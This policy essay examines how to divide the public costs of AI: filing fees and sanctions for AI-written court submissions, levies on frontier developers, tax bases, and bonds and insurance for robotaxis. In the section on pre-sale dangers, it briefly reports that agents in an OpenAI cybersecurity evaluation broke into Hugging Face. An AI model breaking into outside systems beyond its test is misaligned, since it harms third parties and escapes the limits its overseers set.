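The provider can sometimes prevent errors more cheaply, for example by checking every citation against a legal database. This is most practical when a company sells a tool for one purpose. In Britain, a service called Objector has offered AI-written planning objections for £45, so it would be obvious who should pay a charge per objection. A general chatbot's provider can't tell which conversations will end up in court without monitoring them, which would seriously intrude on people seeking legal advice. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* reports that a growing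 number of state lawmakers are asking who should pay when a chatbot gives bad legal advice.

The developer is the hardest party to charge for a particular filing, because it may have licensed its model to hundreds of providers or released it for anyone to download and run privately. A government could divide the total cost among developers by market share, but that would be a levy on the industry, and a developer whose model did not invent citations would still pay for other models' mistakes.

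The fairest way to divide these costs depends on what caused them. Users should pay for false statements and abusive volumes of submissions, specialized providers for defects in their products, and crawler operators for the traffic they create. A software company that shipped a flaw is more responsible for patching it than the AI developer whose model found it. Taxpayers should pay for handling valid claims, as they did before AI.

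### Filing fees, sanctions and crawler charges

A small fee of $7.62 on each of the 10,000 filings could cover the tribunal's $76,200 in costs, although more than four-fifths of the filings did not involve AI. Charging only the filings that the detector flags would be much worse. With the error rates above, it would flag 2,000 filings, including about 412 that people wrote without AI, so about one bill in five would go to the wrong person. An office can use a detector to help estimate its budget, but should never use one to decide whom to bill.

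Fees can also keep out people with good claims. Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal cases in 2013, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, so the fees had not mainly screened out weak cases. Its Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they prevented access to justice. Even small fees can have a large effect. After Ireland began charging €15 for many records requests in 2003, use of its freedom of information law fell by more than half.

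A fee that starts only after a generous number of filings in one case, such as 30, would charge the people who create the most work. The first complaint would cost no more than before, and judges could waive the fee where a case needed the extra filings. But more than a third of self-represented federal plaintiffs already have fee waivers, so the court would also need a way to limit filings that doesn't depend on money.

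Courts can already limit filings. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing without counsel in a case where he had allegedly "flooded" the trial court, often with AI-generated documents (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Such an order is severe, but it affects one person, after a judge has reviewed the record. Unlimited filings also harm access to justice, because other people wait longer. In British Columbia, Justice Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

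Courts can sanction false content whoever or whatever wrote it, so they don't need an AI detector. The researcher Damien Charlotin has counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts penalized people for AI errors, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The amounts vary enormously. A lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, while the penalty in *Allen v. Casper*, a federal case in Illinois, was $1,500, according to Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation*. OPB suggests that earlier penalties have done little to deter people, but a rising number of cases doesn't prove this, because AI use has also risen. Sanctions are a poor way to recover costs because they don't apply to long filings that contain no errors, part of the money often goes to the other side, and the judge has to spend more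 time on the case to impose them.

Records offices can reduce some of the work without charging anyone. mySociety, a British charity that runs a public website for records requests, argues in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) that publishing each answer spares officials duplicate requests. Better guidance helps too. *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests* (Eichler, 2026) reports that Britain's information regulator issued advice on these requests in May 2026, after officials said that many of them misquoted the law or needed clarification.

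Charging crawlers poses less risk to public access, because people can still read the pages for free. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to manage traffic, has offered sites a way to charge crawlers for each page. It works only when a crawler identifies itself or Cloudflare recognizes it, and some crawlers pose as ordinary visitors. Blocking everything that looks automated would also shut out search engines and researchers. A public archive could instead offer its whole collection as one download, priced at the cost of bandwidth. At Read the Docs' rate, that would have been about $70 a terabyte, cheap enough that an honest operator would have little reason to crawl the site page by page.

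## Setting levies on developers of frontier models

A government can charge the developers of frontier models as a group even when a court can't tell which model drafted a filing and so can't bill anyone for it. The right rate depends on whether the levy is meant to pay for overseeing developers, recover the diffuse costs that AI use adds across courts, police forces and other public offices, or discourage dangerous uses. An oversight levy should bring in as much as the regulator spends. A levy for diffuse costs should bring in as much as AI adds to public spending, which nobody has measured well. A levy meant to reduce risk should equal the harm that one more use causes, regardless of how much money it raises.

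### New York's charge for its oversight office

New York has enacted an oversight levy. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive developers' safety plans and incident reports. The department will charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the full cost of administering the law, including overhead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. California's similar law has the same size thresholds but does not include a levy.

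The levy applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. A company that moved its offices to New Jersey would still have to pay as long as it offered the model to New Yorkers.

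The Act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. They could be equal, or based on revenue or on the hours staff spend on each company. The department has experience with this, because it already funds most of its work by charging the banks and insurers it supervises. But it has little time to choose a method. Hochul announced the new office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November the office had opened registration for developers, which closes when the law takes effect.

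The levies will probably be small at first. If the office grew to 10 people at an assumed $250,000 per person a year and five companies registered, each company's equal share would be $500,000 a year. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is about 0.1 percent of revenue.

The penalty for not paying the charge is weak. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement, but the penalty for nonpayment is "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Depending on how the office reads that phrase, the company would owe either twice the assessments or only the original amount. The ban on operating without paying is a much stronger threat, if the state is willing to enforce it.

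### How three other regulators divide their costs

The European Commission divides the cost of supervising the largest online platforms based on each service's average number of monthly users, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025). A cap of 0.05 percent of net income limits each company's bill. Meta expected a fee of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), which is the maximum for a net income of €22 billion. A company that makes no profit pays nothing, however many people use its service. Meta and TikTok complained that this burdened profitable firms and exempted loss-making rivals, as Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reported.

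The objection to the EU's cap on supervision fees is reasonable, and the problem would be worse for AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Under the EU's cap, they would also pay no supervision fee, so taxpayers or profitable companies such as Google would have to cover the cost of regulating them.

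The court annulled Meta's and TikTok's fees in 2025 only because the Commission had put its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act, so the companies still owed a fee for 2023. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the Commission could write a new delegated act or add the method to the one from 2023. The Commission had 12 months from the date the judgments became final, which would have been until late November 2026 if nobody appealed. A state can avoid this problem by putting its formula in the statute or in a properly adopted regulation before it sends the first bill.

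Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, divides the cost of enforcing online safety law among companies according to their revenue. Companies with qualifying worldwide revenue of at least £250 million all pay the same percentage of that revenue, unless they earn less than £10 million from British users. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* says that the total fees will cover but not exceed its costs, and that it will carry any surplus or shortfall into the next year. Ofcom has told companies to plan for a rate of about 0.02 to 0.03 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*.

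Revenue is easier to audit than a count of users, and a company can't avoid a levy on revenue by reporting a loss. But Ofcom's formula takes little account of how much business a company does in Britain. A company with £10 billion in worldwide revenue would pay £2 million to £3 million whether it earned £1 billion or £20 million from British users. If it earned £20 million, the fee would be 10 to 15 percent of its British revenue, which might make it leave Britain.

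The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills by the hour, at a professional rate of $337 for 2026, according to an agency release. At that rate, a 500-hour investigation of an AI developer would cost the company $168,500, and developers that caused no extra work would not pay this charge.

The NRC gets less than a quarter of its fee revenue from hourly billing. It has to recover $818.8 million for the year and expects $188.2 million of that from service fees, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. The other 77 percent comes from annual fees that each licensee pays whether or not it requests any services. Most of a regulator's work, such as writing rules and training inspectors, can't be billed to any one company, and the same would be true of an AI office.

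The NRC also charges applicants for advanced reactors only $154 an hour. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) lists the support costs left out of that rate among those the agency doesn't recover through fees. Taxpayers cover these costs, which subsidizes new designs. A state could subsidize small AI developers in the same way, but it should show the subsidy in its budget so that nobody mistakes the lower rate for the full cost of the work.

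### Dividing a $10 million budget

The choice of formula can change a company's bill a hundredfold. Suppose an AI office spends $10 million a year on four developers, one of which belongs to a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising.

| Developer | Group revenue | AI revenue | Staff hours on its case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate | $350 billion | $20 billion | 3,000 |
| Large lab | $40 billion | $40 billion | 9,000 |
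| Medium lab | $9 billion | $9 billion | 6,000 |
| Small lab | $1 billion | $1 billion | 2,000 |

The office could split the whole budget equally or in proportion to any of these columns. It could also bill the 20,000 hours at $200 each, which would raise $4 million, and split the other $6 million in proportion to AI revenue.

| Developer | Equal shares | By group revenue | By AI revenue | By hours | Hours plus AI revenue |
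|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate | $2,500,000 | $8,750,000 | $2,857,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,314,000 |
| Large lab | $2,500,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,714,000 | $4,500,000 | $5,229,000 |
| Medium lab | $2,500,000 | $225,000 | $1,286,000 | $3,000,000 | $1,971,000 |
| Small lab | $2,500,000 | $25,000 | $143,000 | $1,000,000 | $486,000 |

Group revenue is the worst of these measures, because it makes people who buy search advertising pay for AI oversight. New York counts affiliates' revenue when it decides who is a large developer, so the department might be tempted to use the same figure to set the shares. Equal shares take 0.25 percent of the small lab's revenue but almost none of the conglomerate's. Dividing all expenses by hours is closer to cost, but it charges the small lab $500 an hour, of which $300 is for shared expenses.

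The last column is the best compromise. It costs the four companies about 0.014 percent of their AI revenue in total, less than Ofcom's planning rate. But a company that pays for every hour has a reason not to report incidents, the same weakness that charges per stoppage had for robotaxis. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the office should use the shared $6 million to pay for reading those reports. It can bill a company by the hour for investigating an incident that the company failed to report.

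Companies can fairly object to paying several governments for the same work. If 20 states each set up an office costing $10 million a year, developers would pay $200 million a year, mostly for reading the same safety plans. New York's law lets developers meet an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, but it doesn't reduce the assessment for developers that do. States could share one office, or agree that each will charge only for work that no other state has done.

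### Regulators that depend on the companies they oversee

A regulator funded by fees may go easy on whoever pays the most. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, is the usual example. According to a Senate investigation, Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue in the years before the bank failed in 2008. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their charters, so a strict supervisor risked losing income. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. Agencies with other funding also missed the crisis, so the office's record doesn't prove that fees caused its lax supervision, but the fees clearly created a bad incentive.

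In the example above, the large lab pays 52 percent of the budget. If it left the state, the office would save the $1.8 million it spent on that lab's case but would still need $8.2 million, and the conglomerate's bill would double to $4.6 million. That gives every other payer a reason to want the office to accommodate the large lab. The lab's threat to leave wouldn't be very credible, though, if the fee were its only complaint, because it would give up all its customers in the state to save 0.013 percent of its revenue.

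The regulator's budget should not depend on its relations with any company. Congress sets the NRC's budget each year, although licensees repay most of it, so a reactor owner can't reward the staff with more money. A state legislature could likewise fix the AI office's budget for several years, write the formula into law and keep a reserve large enough to replace a year of payments from the office's biggest payer. Fines should go to the state's general fund.

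Taxpayer funding is also open to pressure, because a legislature can cut an agency's budget after a company complains. A levy makes that less tempting because the cut saves taxpayers nothing. Politicians can also influence a regulator through the terms of its fees. The NRC's 2026 rule, which carries out a presidential order to streamline the agency, puts fixed caps on many service fees. The caps give applicants certainty about their costs, but once a review reaches its cap, the agency must cover the cost of any further questions itself, which gives it a reason to stop asking. An AI regulator should be able to charge more than the cap when a company's late or incomplete answers delay the review.

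### The tax proposals in Congress

The AI taxes proposed in Congress in 2026 would mostly fund spending on workers. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would tax the biggest technology companies on AI and digital advertising and spend the money on programs for workers and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Another bill would impose an excise tax on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, and use the revenue for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentions a proposed excise tax on the energy data centers use, which their operators would pay.

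If every developer owes the same tax per token, developers will probably pass most of it on to customers through higher prices. Those customers include a tenant who uses a $20 subscription to answer an eviction notice. A developer can pass on less of the tax if its customers can easily switch to an untaxed model.

The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that such plans rely on overconfident predictions about how AI will change work over decades. That objection is reasonable against a permanent tax set now to replace wages that people may or may not lose, but it has less force against a charge for costs that a court or police force has already recorded. Ten of the 34 taxes on Ramzanali's list fall on AI companies and products. Ramzanali defends wider purposes, including making companies pay their fair share and limiting their economic and political power. A legislature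 may decide that those purposes justify a tax, but it can't then defend the rate as recovery of public costs.

### Tokens, revenue, users or training compute

To recover diffuse costs, a state must estimate the total and find something to tax. Suppose it estimates that AI adds $20 million a year to the costs of its courts, police and other offices, and that people and businesses there spend $5 billion a year on AI services. A tax of 0.4 percent on those sales would raise that $20 million.

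The estimate is the less reliable part of that calculation. In the earlier example of a tribunal, AI-written filings cost either $76,200 or about $2,700, depending on how long staff took to read them. If the state's estimate were too high by the same factor, the right rate would be 0.014 percent. Until public offices have better records, a state could justify no more than a low rate with a fixed review date.

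The choice of what to tax matters too, because each base leaves out some of the uses that create work for public offices.

| Tax base | The charge rises when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Models read and write more text | Models that people run on their own computers |
| Revenue | Customers spend more | Free chatbots |
| Users | More people sign up | One user whose software sends thousands of messages |
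| Training compute | Developers train larger models | Efficient models, and everything people do with a model after its release |

A levy on tokens would charge more for longer filings, but it would not distinguish between a million tokens of spam and a million tokens of careful legal analysis, as David Friedman argued in a reply to a proposal by the investor Mark Cuban. The AI Daily Brief, which summarizes the reply, adds that companies split text into tokens differently. The same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages. At an assumed 50 cents per million tokens, the levy on a million-token English text would be 50 cents, while the levy on the same content would be up to $1.50 in Mandarin and up to $7.50 in some less common languages.

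A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would double the price of a small model that sells for 50 cents per million and add only 2 percent to the price of one that sells for $25. It would also penalize care, because a legal chatbot that looks up every case before citing it uses more tokens than one that invents a citation. The developer of the careful chatbot would owe more tax, even though that chatbot's filing makes less work for the court.

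A levy on revenue avoids most of the problems of charging per token, because companies already keep audited accounts and revenue doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Its biggest gap is free use, since someone who drafts 40 motions with a free chatbot adds nothing to the developer's sales. Companies also bundle AI with other products. If an office software subscription rises from $20 to $30 when the seller adds a chatbot, the AI revenue is arguably $10, but a seller facing an AI tax would have an incentive to report $2. A regulation could require companies to use the price difference between versions with and without AI, where both exist.

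A levy based on the number of users would count people who pay nothing, but it would treat someone who asks for one recipe a month the same as someone who sends a council a hundred complaints. In the EU, even the method of counting users has been challenged in court.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the worst base for a levy meant to cover diffuse costs. A developer trains a model once, and the number of filings and complaints that follow has little to do with how much compute the training used. Most laboratories also keep the figure secret, so a tax collector would need access to their internal records.

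Compute is becoming a poor guide even to which models are the most capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026) and dated December 4, reports that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. It also reports that better algorithms improved these models more than extra computing power did. A tax on each model above New York's threshold would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

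New York's levy is less exposed to this problem because a single model above the threshold makes the whole company a frontier developer. But a company could arguably avoid the levy by withdrawing every model above the threshold and selling only efficient ones.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That makes the advice more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that burden them more than their competitors. But if the operations needed for a given level of capability halved every year, efficiency gains would offset the tenfold cut in the threshold in a little over three years.

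Over the same period, a fixed compute threshold would also cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that the number of models above any given threshold will keep growing as computing power gets cheaper. A regulator would have to raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models but lower it to include efficient ones. A revenue threshold combined with tests of what a model can do would work better over time than either adjustment.

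Developers can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so a tax on training is the easiest to avoid by relocating. A tax on sales to customers in the state doesn't have this problem, because the customers stay there even if the company moves its computers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to tax on any base. A developer that gives a model away has no sales to tax and can't count the tokens. The state could tax companies that run such models for paying customers, but not a person who runs one at home. Someone who sends thousands of automated complaints would save the most by switching, so a high tax could push the users who cost public offices the most to untaxed models. Few people would switch to avoid a tax of 0.4 percent.

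On balance, revenue from customers in the state is the best base for a levy to cover diffuse costs. It is only a rough measure of the work that AI creates, but companies can report it, auditors can check it, and it doesn't fall just because a company makes a loss or trains its models efficiently.

### Taxing consumers or businesses

A tax on AI revenue can charge the same service twice. Suppose a developer sells a legal software company $60 of access to its model, and that company sells the finished tool to a customer for $100. A tax of 1 percent at both stages comes to $1.60. If the software company had trained its own model, the tax would be $1. The difference favors large companies that build both the model and the product.

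Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine how governments could raise revenue if AI erodes the income from work and consumer spending they now tax. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy*, recommends separating AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use in production. A tax on a chatbot that a household pays for to plan a holiday works like an ordinary sales tax. But if a drug company uses the same model to search for medicines, a tax on tokens or computing power raises the cost of research, and the company may use less AI than would be efficient. Governments usually avoid this problem by taxing final products but not what businesses buy to make them. The two economists suggest that, in the longer term, it may make sense to tax the resources that highly autonomous AI systems accumulate.

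Business use should be exempt from a tax meant to raise money, but that doesn't mean it should be exempt from a charge for public costs. A company that sells AI-written planning objections makes work for council staff, and the council's cost is the same whether the customer is a homeowner or a property developer. A state could tax only the final sale of a service, and include sales to businesses for the kinds of service that create measurable public work.

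### Why one rate fits risk badly

A levy to discourage harm is harder to set, because the harm per use varies so much. The same model can write a wedding speech or a thousand scam messages. The tax should be close to zero on the speech and high on the scam, but the developer often can't tell a regulator which uses are harmful.

In 1973 the economist Peter Diamond worked out the best single rate for this situation. Each use counts in proportion to how much it shrinks when the price goes up:

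best uniform rate = sum over uses of (harm per use × drop in use per $1 of tax) ÷ total drop in use per $1 of tax

The reasoning is that a tax does good only where it changes what people do. If a harmful use would continue at any price, the tax can't prevent it, so that use is irrelevant to setting the rate.

Suppose customers buy 900 units of AI use for office work that harms nobody and 100 units for scams, each of which costs other people $10. Each $1 of tax reduces office work by 45 units. The table shows what happens if scams fall by 1, 5 or 9 units. The gain is the harm avoided minus the value users lose by giving up a use.

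| Drop in scams per $1 of tax | Best uniform rate | Gain at that rate | Gain at a flat $1 | Gain from a $10 tax on scams alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $0.22 | $1 | –$13 | $50 |
| 5 units | $1.00 | $25 | $25 | $250 |
| 9 units | $1.67 | $75 | $63 | $450 |

The average harm across all 1,000 units is $1, and a government that knew only this might set the tax at $1. That works in the middle row, where scammers and office workers cut back by the same percentage. In the top row, scammers hardly respond, and the same tax does more harm than good because it discourages mostly useful work. Even the best uniform rate achieves only 10 percent of the gain from a tax on scams alone in the middle row, and about 2 percent in the top row.

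The top row is probably the most realistic for serious crime. A few dollars of tax means little to someone who expects to steal thousands, but a student or a small charity may notice it.

Benefits to other people lower the rate further. If each unit of office work in the middle row also gave others $1 of benefit, for example through faster medical research, the best uniform rate would fall from $1 to 10 cents. If the benefit exceeded about $1.11, a uniform subsidy would be better than a tax. Nobody knows these figures for AI as a whole, so nobody can be sure that a general tax on AI use is justified on these grounds.

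Governments can improve on a uniform levy by charging developers different rates. Suppose one company blocks 90 of its 100 scam uses and another blocks none. The first causes about 11 cents of harm per remaining unit and the second causes $1. A uniform rate gives neither company a reason to block scams, but a rate based on independent tests would give both a reason. Companies would train their models to pass the tests, so testers would have to keep changing the tests and compare the results with reports from police and banks.

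None of these taxes suits the rarest and largest harms. Almost every question about biology is harmless, but one answer could help somebody build a weapon, and a price per token high enough to deter that person would shut out everyone else. Checks on who gets access and limits on what a model will answer are better suited to preventing such harms, and insurance or bonds can help ensure there is money to compensate victims.

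Some of the danger also arises before a company sells anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents had no customer, so a tax on sales would have charged nothing for them, and McCandlish says a rule relying only on the 10²⁶ threshold also left the incident unregulated. An oversight levy at least pays someone to look at what developers do internally. New York's law requires large developers to send its office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

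## Requiring bonds and insurance for costs that may come later

A fee works badly for a cost that is rare and large, because the company may be bankrupt or gone when the cost comes due. Suppose a robotaxi company has a 1 percent chance each year of collapsing and leaving a city with $750,000 in towing and storage bills. A fee equal to the expected cost would be $7,500 a year. If the company failed in its third year, the city would have collected $22,500 and would have nobody to bill for the rest. A bond or an insurance policy solves this because, before the company starts work, somebody else commits to pay.

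### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. The economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that such a company tends to take too little care because it ignores any harm beyond what it could pay for. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would protect its victims rather than its own assets.

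Suppose a company with $10 million in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 million in harm. It could remove the risk for $300,000 a year, which would spare the public an average of $1 million a year. But the company can't lose more than its $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and it saves money by leaving the risk in place.

Mandatory insurance can correct this if the insurer can see what the company does. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 million would charge at least $1 million a year, but far less once the company had removed the risk, so spending the $300,000 would pay off. If the insurer can't tell a careful company from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and an insured company will have even less to lose than it did without insurance.

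### How a performance bond works

A performance bond involves three parties: the government, the company and a surety, which is usually an insurance company. For a robotaxi fleet, it could work like this:

1. The city writes an obligation into the permit that anyone can check, such as removing every car from public property within 72 hours after the permit ends. It also sets the amount of the bond.
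2. The company applies to a surety, which examines its finances and typically charges 1 to 3 percent of the bond amount each year. The company, and often its parent, promises to repay anything the surety pays out. A weak company may also have to deposit collateral.
3. If cars are still on the street after 72 hours, the city declares a default and sends its evidence to the company and the surety.
4. The surety investigates, then either has the cars removed or pays the city's documented costs, up to the bond amount.
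5. The surety bills the company. If the company is bankrupt, the surety has to wait with the other creditors and may recover little, but the city already has its money.

The last step separates a bond from insurance. An insurer expects to pay some claims out of its premiums, while a surety expects the company to repay every loss. The company therefore still has a reason to collect its own cars.

A surety can usually cancel a bond with 30 or 60 days' notice, and is most likely to do so when the company is in trouble. The permit should therefore treat failure to replace a canceled bond as a default, so that the city can claim while the old bond is still in force. A surety can also dispute whether a default happened. A bank's letter of credit pays faster, because the bank normally has to pay once the city presents the right documents. However, it reduces how much the company can borrow. Utilities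 accept similar collateral from data centers.

### Abandoned bikes and mines

In the summer of 2022, the bike and scooter company Bolt Mobility stopped answering its phones and left equipment on the streets of several American cities, including about 100 electric bikes with dead batteries in the Burlington, Vermont, area. Seattle's 2017 bike-share rules required a bond of $80 per bike, or $8,000 for 100 bikes. That would pay a crew of two, at an assumed $75 an hour each, for about 53 hours, or about half an hour per bike. A small bond is enough when the job is small and predictable. Portland, Oregon, had a warning that summer, because Bolt had failed to show the city that its insurance was up to date.

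Mines are a harder case, because cleanup can cost many millions and take decades. Companies that mine metals on federal land have to guarantee the cost of restoring it. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 52 of 1,463 such operations had guarantees too small to cover that cost. The Bureau of Land Management had put the total shortfall at $28 million, but the GAO found it was $61 million. The bureau had let surplus guarantees at some mines offset shortages at others, although a bond for one mine can't pay for cleaning up another. A city would make the same mistake if it added together the bonds of several robotaxi companies to judge whether they were large enough.

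Several states let large coal companies "self-bond", meaning a company with strong finances could guarantee the cleanup with only its own promise. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. In 2018 the GAO recommended that Congress consider ending the practice.

### A removal bond for 200 robotaxis

A robotaxi company can leave a market without going bankrupt. California revoked Cruise's driverless permit after an October 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise, which announced in February 2025 that its passenger service would not return, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). General Motors could afford to collect Cruise's cars, but a startup whose investors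 had stopped funding it might not be able to.

The District of Columbia has charged drivers $100 for a tow and $25 a day for storage, and New York City has charged $185 for a tow and $20 a day for storage. The table applies the District's rates to a fleet of 200 cars, the limit in its failed robotaxi bill. It assumes that the company shuts down suddenly and the city has to remove every car.

| Item | Owner or lender collects the cars quickly | Long bankruptcy |
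|---|---|---|
| Towing | $100 a car: $20,000 | $300 a car for flatbed trucks at short notice (assumed): $60,000 |
| Storage at $25 a day | 30 days: $150,000 | 120 days: $600,000 |
| Police at the scene, half an hour per car at $175 an hour | 50 cars: $4,375 | 200 cars: $17,500 |
| Lawyers at $250 an hour | 100 hours: $25,000 | 300 hours: $75,000 |
| Total | $199,375 | $752,500 |
| Per car | $997 | $3,763 |

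Storage makes up at least three-quarters of both totals, so the length of the bankruptcy affects the cost far more than the price of a tow does. With New York's rates, the first total would fall by only $13,000. A bankruptcy normally stops creditors from selling a company's property without the court's permission, so the cars could sit for months. A city could cut the cost by renting an empty lot in advance instead of using impound spaces.

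A bond of $750,000 would cover nearly all of the higher estimate. At 1 to 3 percent of its value, the bond would cost the company $7,500 to $22,500 a year, or at most about $113 per car. The District's original bill would have charged $10,000 per car per year in fees without requiring a removal bond. If the fleet grew to 1,000 cars, the bond would have to grow to about $3.75 million, so the permit should set the bond amount per car.

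A used robotaxi is worth much more than a broken bike, so its owner or lender will probably want it back, which makes abandonment less likely. A city might reasonably accept a smaller bond from a company whose lender has already accepted its plan for collecting the cars. But the city should not waive the bond just because the company has a rich parent. A parent usually isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts unless it has agreed to be, and an unsecured promise from the parent would be the same kind of guarantee that failed with coal.

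### What $5 million in liability coverage pays for

California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in court judgments for injuries, deaths and property damage. They can do this with insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. The bill before the Council of the District of Columbia would have required $5 million in liability coverage or self-insurance for each car.

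This coverage mainly protects people whom the cars injure. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian or damages a city's fire engine, the pedestrian or the city can file a claim. But an insurer pays only what the company legally owes, and a company doesn't normally owe a city for ordinary police or fire service. Even if an ordinance made the company liable for a crew's time, the insurer could argue that wages are neither an injury nor damage to property. The policy is also unlikely to pay for towing 200 abandoned cars that haven't hit anything.

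California's surety bond option can mislead officials because it guarantees payment of judgments but doesn't cover removing cars. Many scooter permits made the city an "additional insured" on the company's policy, which helps if an injured rider sues the city but doesn't reimburse staff time. A city that wants its own costs covered has to name them in the bond.

### How nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

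Frontier models could cause losses far larger than any removal bond would cover, for example through a cyberattack that damages a power grid. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has governed how the United States pays for rare disasters at nuclear plants. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion across about 95 reactors. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate anyone still unpaid.

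The Act also defines liability to include the reasonable additional costs that states and local governments incur in responding to a nuclear accident or a precautionary evacuation. A city near a reactor could therefore claim the kind of response costs that Flagstaff could not recover from a railroad.

Private insurers price the $500 million policies. The shared payment is the same for every reactor, however safe it is, but it gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. The main objection is that the cap frees owners from paying for any harm above about $15.5 billion. The system has also never faced a loss near that size. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

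*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) considers the nuclear system a successful precedent for AI. Trout, an independent researcher, argues that insurers can act partly as regulators by studying risks and rewarding safer designs, though they can't replace regulation. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to provide the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times a reactor's share. An AI disaster could also scare investors away from all five just when they had to pay.

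*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurance markets without exceeding their capacity. It describes larger catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, as almost impossible for private companies to insure.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

A mandate to buy insurance works only if somebody sells it, and many insurers are moving to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording, effective January 1, 2026, that removes generative AI from general liability coverage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists a broader exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley filed in late 2025 for policies covering directors, professional errors and pension managers. AIG and Great American, among others,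 also filed exclusions.

In July 2026, insurers were apparently preparing to exclude AI from their policies, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By October, brokers were urging businesses to check whether their policies still covered it, Recamara (2026) reported in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*. That month John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Doyle has a financial interest, since brokers earn money by arranging coverage, but businesses may indeed find it hard to tell whether AI caused a loss or was only one of the tools involved.

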